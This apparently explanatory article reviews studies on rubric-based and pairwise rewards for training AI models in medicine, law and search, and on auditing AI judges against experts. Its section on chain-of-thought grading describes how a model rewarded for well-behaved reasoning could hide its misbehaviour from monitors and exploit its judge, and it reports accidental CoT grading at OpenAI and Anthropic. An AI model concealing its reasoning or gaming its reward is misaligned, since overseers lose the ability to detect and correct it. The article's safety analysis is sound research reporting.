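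The science result is smaller but in one way more convincing, because the policy can't raise its score by writing in a style that the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores highly. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, but on GPQA-Diamond a program extracts the chosen option, and GPT-4o is used only when the program can't find one.

The most informative comparison uses HealthBench conversations, which already have rubrics written by physicians. The researchers set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and trained policies on about 3,500 others, changing only the source of the training signal.

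| Training signal | Score on 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Three of these rows show different ways of using expert answers. Training the policy to imitate them worked worst. Having the judge compare the policy's answers with them added more than 11 points, and turning them into rubrics first added another four. Expert answers were apparently more useful to this policy as a source of criteria than as text to copy, although the test also uses criteria, which favours a policy trained on them.

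Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer had almost no advantage over giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than grading against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

Training with AI-written rubrics based on reference answers worked as well as training with physicians' rubrics. This is impressive because physicians also wrote the test criteria, so the policy trained on physicians' rubrics had practised on the same kind of criteria. The AI-written rubrics still relied on experts for the reference answers, so the result doesn't show that experts are unnecessary. The next section covers how developers can bring in expert knowledge.

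Gunjal and colleagues also tested rubrics with parts removed. The score was 37.2% with the full rubrics and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Leaving out the pitfalls did not change the score, and leaving out the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The researchers suspect the pitfalls didn't help because predicting which mistakes matter takes experience of the field, which makes it hard for a model. Confusing wording like that in the bicarbonate rubric could be another reason.

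These differences are too small to settle how to design a rubric. The paper reports both 35.9% and 37.2% for what looks like the same setup, in which o3-mini writes full rubrics from reference answers. If two such runs can differ by 1.3 points, the 1.6-point gain from dropping the labels may well be chance, but the weights still had no measurable benefit here.

Which model wrote the rubrics also had a modest effect. Without reference answers, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics by GPT-4o-mini and the largest Qwen model both led to 32.7%. Those by the smallest Qwen model led to 31.9%, slightly better than those by a Qwen model over four times its size.

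Another set of runs varied the judge. Rubrics helped most with the smallest one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the trained policy's score rose from 22.0% with an overall grade to 26.7% with a rubric. With GPT-4o-mini it rose from 25.3% to 27.9%. The two medium-sized Qwen judges gained only 0.8 and 0.1 points. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the spread in scores is nearly the same with rubrics (2.9 points) as without (3.4). The results better support the claim that a rubric can compensate for a weak judge.

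Rubrics also helped in a separate test that involved no training. For 3,027 HealthBench questions, the researchers took a clinician-approved answer and had the model o3 write a worse version, for instance by removing a warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People then checked that each new version was worse. Judges of every size rated the better answer higher more often when they had a rubric, and the small judges improved most. This may be an easy test for rubrics, because their criteria tend to name warnings and specific advice.

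### Rubrics and comparisons in legal work

Legal work is harder to break down into such points. Two memos can cite the same clauses and reach the same conclusion, yet a law firm partner may find one much better argued. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics capture that difference as well as direct comparisons do.

The study used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to revise an indemnification clause to favour the client, and another is to draft questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The rubric awards points for substance, structure and style and deducts them for faults such as invented facts.

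Legal memos have no answer key, so the researchers created differences in quality themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each piece of work at each of three levels. The instructions differed only in whether they asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work.

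The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one version from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

The lawyers' comparisons came much closer to the intended order than their rubric scores did. The researchers pooled the judgments on each task and measured how well the resulting ranking matched the order excellent, good, intermediate. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

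The gap is much smaller for individual judgments. A lawyer comparing two pieces of work chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put the two in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling the lawyers' choices produces a near-perfect ranking despite their modest individual accuracy. Each pair of levels on a task received 17 choices on average, and if 17 independent people are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time.

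A reward model learns from thousands of choices and can average out their errors, so the pooled result better indicates what it could learn. A judge that grades during training usually sees each answer once, and its errors go straight into the reward. For that use, the advantage of comparisons is closer to 13 percentage points than to the gap between 0.908 and 0.150.

When Yang and colleagues compared excellent with intermediate work criterion by criterion, the two received the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent work received more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. One model wrote all the versions from the same documents, so they probably tended to include and omit the same information. Criteria that tie in this way contribute nothing under GRPO. A rubric that improves a weak policy a lot may therefore improve a strong one very little, because the strong policy's answers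 differ mainly in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

AI judges showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 0.421 with comparisons and −0.250 with rubrics. In individual judgments, its rubric scores ranked the better work higher only 42.7% of the time, which is below chance. Deductions were largely responsible. On average, excellent work earned more points than intermediate work (10.3 versus 9.4) but also lost more to deductions (3.0 versus 1.9). After deductions, the averages were 7.5 for intermediate work, 7.6 for good work and 7.3 for excellent work. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent work above intermediate work on 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, since there were only 30 tasks. For the lawyers, removing deductions made little difference.

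All eight AI judges the researchers tested did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level work 89.0% of the time when comparing pairs and 46.5% of the time when using rubrics. At first sight, this seems a strong case for giving up on rubrics in law.

Length confounds the comparison, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more when the instructions asked for better work. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level version was also longer, so a judge that always chose the longer text would have outscored every lawyer and model in the study.

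Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept the excellent version of each pair and generated a new weaker version that was longer. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent version in 70.3% of these pairs, but now preferred it in 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half of this 26.6-point drop, or about 13.3 points. Length then explains 66% of the original 20.3-point lead over chance, leaving 7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 13.2) for everything else.

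On these figures, lawyers comparing texts of equal length would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures can't be compared directly, because nobody scored the lengthened versions with a rubric, but the advantage of comparisons could be much smaller than it first appeared. A longer memo may be better because it covers an exception that a shorter one misses, and the experiment can't separate such useful detail from padding. Rewriting a text to reach a word count may also change its quality in other ways.

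Another reason for caution is that the most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, chose the higher-level work in only 55.7% of comparisons, and their rubric scores matched the intended order 50.6% of the time. They may have judged carelessly, or perhaps senior lawyers don't value what Claude Opus 4.6 writes when told to be excellent. If the second explanation is right, the intended order is a doubtful standard for judging either method.

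The artificial levels also raise all six qualities at once, while real work is often strong in one respect and weak in another. The researchers tested texts with mixed strengths with GPT-5.4 and found a similar advantage for comparisons, 58% against 45%, though lawyers didn't judge these texts. All the tasks come from American commercial practice. Each task also has only one rubric, and other rubrics might have done better.

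### Choosing between them

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with overall grades but didn't train a policy on pairwise preferences. Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with pairwise choices but didn't train any policy. Neither study shows whether rubrics or pairwise preferences make the better reward.

Rubrics suit questions where an expert can say in advance what a good answer contains, such as the dose and the warning in the bicarbonate case. They also suit work that someone must audit, because each point has a stated reason and a developer can find the criterion that went wrong. Comparisons are more promising for a brief or a negotiating strategy, where experts can recognize quality more easily than they can list its parts. Developers who use comparisons need to control for length, or the policy is likely to learn to write longer answers.

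The forms of feedback also differ in how many judgments they require. A group of 16 answers contains 120 possible pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Checking 16 answers against an average of 7.5 criteria, one criterion at a time, also takes 120 decisions, while giving each answer a single rating takes 16. A developer can sample fewer pairs or use comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores answers with little compute. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the forms, for example by giving graders a rubric to guide their comparison of two texts, but they did not test this.

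### Whether the judge reads the reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in a long chain of thought before writing the answer that the user sees, so a developer has to decide whether the judge should read the chain of thought too. Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics for the final output from rubrics for the process, which assess intermediate steps. The argument for process rubrics is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty logic. For example, it might misread a patient's weight, make an arithmetic error that cancels out the first mistake, and arrive at a safe dose. A judge that sees only the dose would give full marks, and the training update would make the faulty reasoning more likely as well.

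OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought (its step-by-step reasoning). The aim is to stop models from learning to evade monitoring of that reasoning.

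OpenAI monitors chains of thought for signs that a model is misbehaving, such as a plan to cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives the fuller argument against grading them. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, training reinforces whatever reasoning earns a good grade, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. A model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might keep misbehaving but leave out the incriminating thoughts, and developers would lose one way of noticing that it is exploiting its judge.

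The rule has been hard to follow. OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought, but an automated check found that graders had seen them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss in its ability to monitor these models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review, mostly agreed with this analysis. Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same error had affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it.

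A model's chain of thought may become less informative even if the judge never sees it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers treat this control as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model will be to monitor.

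*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The reward is a statistical measure of how informative it is, so no judge has to approve of the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less informative, and the reasoning became easier to monitor. The method doesn't check whether the reasoning is medically or legally sound.

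In expert fields, a developer can still have the judge assess reasoning that belongs in the final answer. The bicarbonate rubric gives credit for showing the calculation, which a doctor would want to see anyway. The judge can then penalize a wrong formula without reading the chain of thought. But the answer doesn't show whether the policy used that calculation to get the dose or wrote it afterwards because the rubric rewards it.

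## Putting expert knowledge into the feedback

A general-purpose judge can't reliably catch a mistake that it would make itself, so developers try to give it knowledge it lacks. That knowledge can come from published guidelines, exam answers or research papers, from specialists who grade a small sample, or from records of what clinicians do at work.

### Published guidelines

The American College of Radiology publishes criteria for choosing medical scans. For nearly 30 years, its expert panels have reviewed the research on each clinical scenario and rated the possible procedures as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. By September 2025 the criteria covered 257 topics, so a developer can find thousands of expert judgments, each with a written explanation.

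Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, turned 30 of these topics into about 1,800 questions about whether a particular procedure suits a particular version of a condition. They left out cases on which the panels had not agreed. A language model condensed each written explanation into short factual claims, and people checked for errors and omissions. They then used GRPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reason about each case and choose a rating.

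One of their rewards compares the policy's reasoning with the panel's. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as the maximum. For each of the panel's *N* claims, the reward finds the most similar sentence in the policy's reasoning and averages the results:

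$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{rating correct}] \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(e_i^{\text{panel}}, e_j^{\text{policy}})$$

The first factor is 1 if the policy chose the panel's rating and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the panel gave three reasons, and the closest sentences in the policy's reasoning score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The reward is 0.7 if the policy chose the panel's rating and 0 if it didn't, however good its reasoning is.

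The table gives the results as macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each of the three ratings equally. About 64% of the entries are "usually not appropriate", so a model that always gave that rating would score about 26%.

| Model | Conditions seen in training | Four new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the right rating and format only | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Same rewards, with research abstracts in the prompt | 45.6% | 40.5% |
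| Abstracts, plus an AI judge's score for the reasoning | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Abstracts, plus similarity to the panel's reasons | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Imitation of the panel's ratings, without reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama model with 405 billion parameters, no extra training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

Most of the improvement on familiar conditions came from giving the policy the research that the guidelines cite, which added 12 points. Rewarding the reasoning added another 6 or 7. The similarity reward did about as well as the AI judge, and training with it took 1.3 times as long as training the simplest version, compared with 1.8 times for the judge.

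The results on new conditions are less encouraging. The large untrained model did best, and simple imitation did almost as well as the similarity reward. The test covered only four conditions, but its results give little reason to think that the policy learned a way of reasoning that carries over to topics outside the guidelines.

The similarity reward also does not penalize a false statement added to otherwise good reasoning, because its formula counts only the best match to each of the panel's claims. Similarity is a poor test of truth too, since "MRI is indicated" and "MRI is not indicated" share nearly all their words. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that both of their reasoning rewards may overlook logical errors and clinical nuances.

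### Reference reasoning and medical entities

Most medical questions have no published explanation of this kind. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, had an AI model write the explanations instead. They were training a model to search a library of medical papers, books, guidelines and encyclopedia entries while answering questions. Their 10,521 training questions came mostly from medical exams, with some rare-disease cases. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, attempted each question up to 16 times. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the attempts from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only attempts with the top score, which left about five per question.

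DeepSeek-V3 then breaks the reasoning into triples, each made up of two medical entities and the relation between them, such as "warfarin, raises the risk of, bleeding". It does the same with the policy's reasoning during training. The reward for reasoning adds up three scores that compare the policy's reasoning with the reference: the similarity of the whole text, the overlap in entities and relations, and the overlap in chains of linked triples, which gives longer chains more weight.

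The overlap is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Suppose the reference contains atrial fibrillation, stroke, warfarin and bleeding, and the policy's output contains the first three and aspirin. They share three of five entities, so the overlap is 0.6. Without aspirin, it would be three of four, or 0.75. Irrelevant additions therefore lower the policy's score, unlike in the imaging study. Correct additions that are missing from the reference also lower it, although the policy is scored against whichever reference it matches best.

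Training has three stages. The first combines the reasoning reward with rewards for the right answer, the required format and at least three searches. The second drops the reasoning reward and instead scores the documents the policy finds. A systematic review scores 6 points and expert opinion scores 1, following the ranking used in evidence-based medicine. The reward also rises with the share of the policy's triples that come from those documents. The third stage rewards only the answer and the format.

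A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.0% on the medical tests after this training. ReSearch, a general method for teaching models to search, reached 50.0% with the same questions. When Lu and colleagues stopped rewarding overlap in entities and relations, the average fell to 52.6%, the largest drop from removing any one part of the reasoning and search rewards. When they stopped rewarding similarity of the whole text, it fell only to 54.8%. Checking for the right diseases, drugs and links was apparently more useful than checking for similar prose.

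Experts contributed little beyond the exam answers and the ranking of evidence. DeepSeek models wrote and filtered the reference reasoning, extracted the triples and rated the documents. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, both in training and in the final tests, so a consistent factual error by that model could pass through every step. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The ranking of evidence is crude for rare diseases, where a case report worth 2 points may be the only relevant document.

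### A hundred graded examples

Asking specialists for a small amount of new work can fill some of these gaps. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade roughly 100 examples for their query-rewriting system, including rewrites that changed the question, rewrites that copied it, and both successful and failed searches. For each example, the expert rated how well the returned documents answered the question on a scale from 0 to 2, then rated four qualities of the rewrite on the same scale.

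Those qualities became the rubric. Preserving what the user wants to know has a weight of 0.35. Naming the key people, places or terms has 0.25, as does adding specific search terms, and being a clean, single-line query has 0.15. An AI judge applies the rubric to every new rewrite, and its score is combined with an automatic one:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

The automatic part checks whether documents containing the known answer rank near the top of the results. It also deducts points if the rewrite drops important words from the question or contains stray text. If the automatic part comes to 0.5 and the judge gives the rewrite full marks except for 1 out of 2 on key terms, the expert part is 0.875. With *a* = 0.7, the reward is then 0.61.

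Rewriting questions improved retrieval only when the reward included the experts' criteria. With the original question, a document containing the answer appeared in the top three results 71.9% of the time. When a policy trained on a pass-or-fail reward rewrote the question, the figure fell to 68.0%, almost the same as when an untrained model rewrote it. Training on the automatic score alone brought the figure back to 71.9%, and adding the expert rubric raised it to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on *a*.

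The rubric also made the result less dependent on the training setup. When the researchers trained the policy to get answers into the top ten results and tested it on the top three, the version without the rubric fell to 69.0%, while the versions with it stayed at about 73.6%. These figures come from single training runs, but two AI judges not used in training also preferred the final answers produced with the rubric.

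Bansal and colleagues sensibly checked the judge against the experts' ratings before training began, but they don't report how often the two agreed. Even high agreement would be hard to interpret, because the 100 ratings used for the check also supplied examples for the judge's prompt. Because the training questions were general, the rubric describes a good search query and contains no financial knowledge. A financial version would need new criteria from specialists. Bansal and colleagues warn that any blind spot in this small group's judgment would then become part of the reward for every query.

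### Judges built for one field

Some developers build a judge for a whole field. In an early medical example, *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), Chen, Cai and colleagues started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions and discarded those that were too easy or might have more than one right answer. GPT-4o rewrote the remaining 40,000 as open questions. As the judge during training, GPT-4o only had to compare the policy's final answer with the known one. A program that looks for identical text would fail here, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis.

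A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response that skipped the reasoning 0. Reinforcement learning on half of the questions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on medical tests from 59.8% to 63.9%. The judge needed only enough medical knowledge to recognize synonyms, because the exam writers had already supplied the answers. The judge didn't grade the reasoning, and the method can't use questions that lack a single right answer, including much of what patients ask.

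To cover those questions, the Chinese company Baichuan developed a model that writes a new rubric for each consultation. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that the developers first asked language models for rubrics directly, but the results were too uniform and sometimes missed the main point of a case. They then had medical experts define the qualities to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, sensible questioning and empathy. Language models proposed criteria for each case, and the experts chose the ones that fitted and gave them weights from −10 to 10. Other models expanded this set, and Baichuan used the result to train a smaller model that could write rubrics efficiently during training.

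The policy trains in consultations with simulated patients, whose details come from real medical records. The simulator gives each patient a personality and social background, so one may resist expensive treatment and another may ask for evidence. A separate component checks the patient's replies against the record. Without it, simulated patients tended to volunteer details that a doctor should have to ask for, which made the consultation too easy.

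Baichuan tested the rubric writer on 100 cases and reports 92.7% consistency with experts. This result is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4.1 made the comparison and counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same quality. A criterion requiring 5 mg of a drug could match one requiring 50 mg, since both concern treatment. The experts had also chosen their criteria from model-written candidates, which probably made agreement more likely.

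The finished 32-billion-parameter model scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard, which only GPT-5 had done at the time. Its training also included medical material and worked examples, so the score alone doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Fleming-R1* that Baichuan's rewards favour fluency and empathy over catching errors in reasoning, but they don't test this. They limit the reward for their own medical model to a correct answer and the required format, so that the model has fewer flaws to exploit. This also gives up feedback that can help. In the imaging study, rewarding the reasoning as well improved results on both familiar and new conditions.

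In mathematics, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the need for expert labels further. They first trained a model to grade proofs using scores from experts. A grader that learns only to predict the score can correctly give a flawed proof a low score but cite an error that isn't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this with meta-verification, a second check on whether the problems the grader reports are real. For proofs that were hard to grade, the researchers used more computation for checking and turned the outcome into a new training label, with no human involved. The improved grader then helped train a better proof writer, and the two improved in turn.

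This approach suits mathematics because a reader can check a proof by working through the text. In medicine, checking an answer often requires facts from outside it, such as a trial result or a revised guideline. A judge that has learned the wrong dose can approve an answer containing that dose every time it checks. Extra computation would help there only if the judge also looked up the facts.

### Criteria from research papers

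Published papers can supply criteria for work that has no answer key. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel and colleagues used a model to extract a research goal and a matching rubric from each paper. The policy is given the goal and writes a research plan, which a frozen copy of the original policy grades using the rubric. The copy has no more knowledge than the policy had at the start, but the rubric gives it specific criteria to check.

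Machine learning experts spent 225 hours evaluating the method. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. This is better evidence than most methods in this section have, because experts in the field judged the results. However, they judged only the written plans, and a plan that reads well may fail when carried out. For medical papers, the evaluation relied on other AI models. A rubric taken from one paper may also favour that paper's approach and give too little credit to a different plan that would work as well.

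### Clinicians' overrides

Doctors already judge computer recommendations as part of their work. A review of medication alerts found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of them, depending on the study. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose using such decisions to train a reward model. Each override gives a preference pair, with the clinician's choice preferred to the recommendation. They report no trial of the method. As an illustration, they estimate that 50 clinicians could produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months.

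Clinicians override good advice as well as bad. Suppose a system recommends that a family doctor start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions, but the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The doctor may know something that isn't in the record, disagree with the recommendation, lack time, have to follow a clinic rule, or never have prescribed the drug before. Singh and colleagues argue that only disagreement with the recommendation should change the reward model directly. But clinicians don't usually record their reasons in these terms, so the system would have to infer them.

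Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. They add a multiplier to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

Here *r* is the recommendation, *a′* is what the clinician did instead, *R* is the value of each action, and *κ* is the clinician's estimated skill from 0 to 1. Suppose the system recommends a useful drug, and 35 of 50 clinicians reject it because they lack experience with it, while the other 15, who are experienced, accept it. If every response counts equally, the rejections outweigh the acceptances, and the system learns to stop recommending the drug. The paper calls this suppression bias.

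Suppose instead that the two groups have skill values of 0.2 and 0.9, and that each choice counts in proportion to its weight. With *β*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 and *β*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, the 35 rejections add up to 9.8 and the 15 acceptances to 13.7, so the drug wins. With *β*<sub>0</sub> = 0.8 and *β*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, the rejections win again, by 29.4 to 14.7. The protection therefore depends on *β*<sub>0</sub> and *β*<sub>1</sub>, and Singh and colleagues give no values for them.

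Estimating skill is also circular. The system would rate clinicians as more skilled when the reward model predicts their choices well, so an excellent doctor who sees a problem the model misses could get a low rating. The proposed safeguard is to check the finished reward model against what happened to patients. But sicker patients may be more likely to get a referral, and a simple comparison would then make it look as if the referral caused their worse results.

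Singh and colleagues also point out that a system can't learn from recommendations it has stopped making. If it wrongly drops one, clinicians no longer have the chance to accept it. They suggest occasionally bringing back dropped recommendations in test cases and comparing the system with published guidelines.

The table sets these sources side by side.

| Source of expertise | Expert effort | Coverage | Typical blind spot |
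|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidelines | No new work; panels have already written them | Conditions in the guideline on which the panel agreed | False statements added to reasoning that otherwise matches |
| Exam answers checked by a judge | No new work | Questions with one right answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Reference reasoning written by AI | Little beyond the exam answers | Questions that the AI model can already solve | Mistakes that the AI model makes consistently |
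| Small graded sample | About 100 graded examples | One narrow task | Problems that don't occur in the sample |
| Trained rubric writer | Experts choose and weight criteria for a starting set of cases | Open-ended consultations | Criteria on the right subject with the wrong content |
| Trained proof grader | Expert scores at the start | Work that a reader can check from the text | Facts that the text doesn't contain |
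| Criteria from research papers | None to write them; 225 hours to evaluate the method | Fields with many published papers | Good plans that differ from the paper's |
| Clinicians' overrides (proposed) | No separate grading, but follow-up of patients | Recommendations that the system still makes | Good advice that clinicians reject for lack of experience |

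## Testing the judge against human experts

A good rubric and expert knowledge don't help if the judge applies the criteria wrongly. Developers can check for this before training by having experts grade a sample of answers and comparing their decisions with the judge's.

### Setting up the audit

The sample should come from the policy. A judge that spots the mistakes in one model's answers may miss those in another's, so a test on an older model's answers can misstate the judge's accuracy on the policy's answers. It helps to include several answers to each question, because GRPO compares answers to the same question.

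The experts decide whether each answer meets each criterion. They don't see the judge's decisions or each other's, since a grader who knows that the judge gave credit may look for reasons to agree. At least two experts should grade a good share of the answers, because with only one, a developer can't tell whether the judge made a mistake or the question is one on which experts differ.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *JHealthBench-L*, when they adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. For each case, two physicians who had not worked on it independently graded a model's answer. They also reviewed the criteria without knowing whether each came from a translation, a language model or a specialist. A group centred on physicians then settled the disagreements, which left 997 graded criteria for testing automated judges. The answers came from an existing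 commercial model, so a developer training a different model would still need a new sample of answers.

Experts also need a way to object to a criterion. One HealthBench case about a cough syrup has a criterion that penalizes a claim about the ingredients. If a translator only replaced the syrup's name with that of a Japanese product, the criterion would penalize an accurate statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. A judge and an expert who both applied the criterion as written would agree, but the reward would be wrong.

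Evaluators should compare the judge with the experts on each criterion, because errors can cancel out in the total score. A judge that wrongly credits a dose and wrongly rejects a warning of equal weight still gives the correct total. Running the judge twice on the same answers is also worthwhile, since Hisada and colleagues estimate that regrading alone changes 7.3% of verdicts.

### A worked example

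Suppose experts check 200 criteria across a sample of the policy's medical answers. They find that the answers meet 120 and miss 80. The judge then grades the same answers.

| | Judge gives credit | Judge gives no credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say met | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Experts say not met | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of decisions on which the judge and the experts match, here (110 + 64)/200 = 87%. The false-negative rate is the share of met criteria that the judge rejects, 10/120 = 8.3%. The false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that it credits, 16/80 = 20%, so the judge rewards one error or omission in five despite 87% agreement overall.

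Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The experts mark 60% of the criteria as met and the judge 63%. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.60 × 0.63 + 0.40 × 0.37 = 52.6% of the criteria. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.870 - 0.526}{1 - 0.526} \approx 0.73$$

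A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Many studies report F1 instead, which compares the correct decisions of one kind with the errors. For the criteria that the answers meet, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 110}{2 \times 110 + 16 + 10} \approx 0.89$$

The same calculation for unmet criteria, with 64 in place of 110, gives 0.83. The average of the two scores, called macro F1, is 0.86. Zheng and colleagues use macro F1 in ClinConsensus because it gives met and unmet criteria equal weight even if one is much more common.

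*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 77% of the physicians' decisions in HealthBench's test data were "met". A judge that always answered "met", without reading anything, would therefore agree with 77% of those decisions, but its kappa would be 0 and its macro F1 only 0.44.

Kappa and F1 expose a judge like that, but they don't show which way a judge errs. The table compares the judge in the example with two others that also make 26 mistakes.

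| Mistakes in 200 decisions | Agreement | False negatives | False positives | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong rejections, 16 wrong credits | 87% | 8.3% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 26 wrong rejections | 87% | 21.7% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 26 wrong credits | 87% | 0% | 32.5% | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The kappas in the second and third rows differ by only 0.03, but the judge in the second row never rewards an unmet criterion, while the one in the third row rewards almost a third of them. A developer needs both error rates because the two kinds of error affect training differently (see the next section).

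The 20% is uncertain because it rests on only 80 unmet criteria. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/80), or about 9 points either way. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 246 unmet criteria, or about 615 criteria in total if the answers still missed 40%. The true margin is probably wider because criteria for the same answer aren't independent. A judge that misreads one sentence may get several of them wrong.

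A judge can also do much worse in one subject than it does on average. Suppose 20 of the 80 unmet criteria concern doses, and the judge credits nine of these and seven of the other 60. Its false-positive rate is then 45% for doses and 12% for everything else. Twenty criteria are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large enough that the experts should probably grade more answers about doses before training starts.

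### How judges compare with experts

HealthBench includes one of the largest tests of this kind. Its 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians on each case. Borgohain and Mariathas, who reanalysed the data, cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

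This is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Given how often they marked criteria as met, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone, so their kappa is a little under 0.4.

The test also covers only the 34 criteria of HealthBench Consensus, which recur across many conversations. Physicians wrote most of the benchmark's other criteria for one conversation each. A judge could be good at deciding whether an answer refers an emergency to a hospital, which comes up often, but poor at checking a particular drug interaction.

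Strong judges also differ among themselves. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test of three judge models from different families on pairs of HealthBench answers. Each pair consisted of an original answer and a copy into which another model had put errors, and each judge's grades favoured the original, the copy or neither. All three judges gave the same result for 37.6% of the pairs, exactly two agreed for 53.6%, and all three differed for 8.8%. Agreeing on these results is harder than agreeing on single criteria, because one changed decision can turn a tie into a win, but the test is closer to the comparisons that GRPO makes.

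For law and finance, the best evidence comes from *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 questions with rubrics written by professionals. The legal contributors had law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three AI judges decided whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion.

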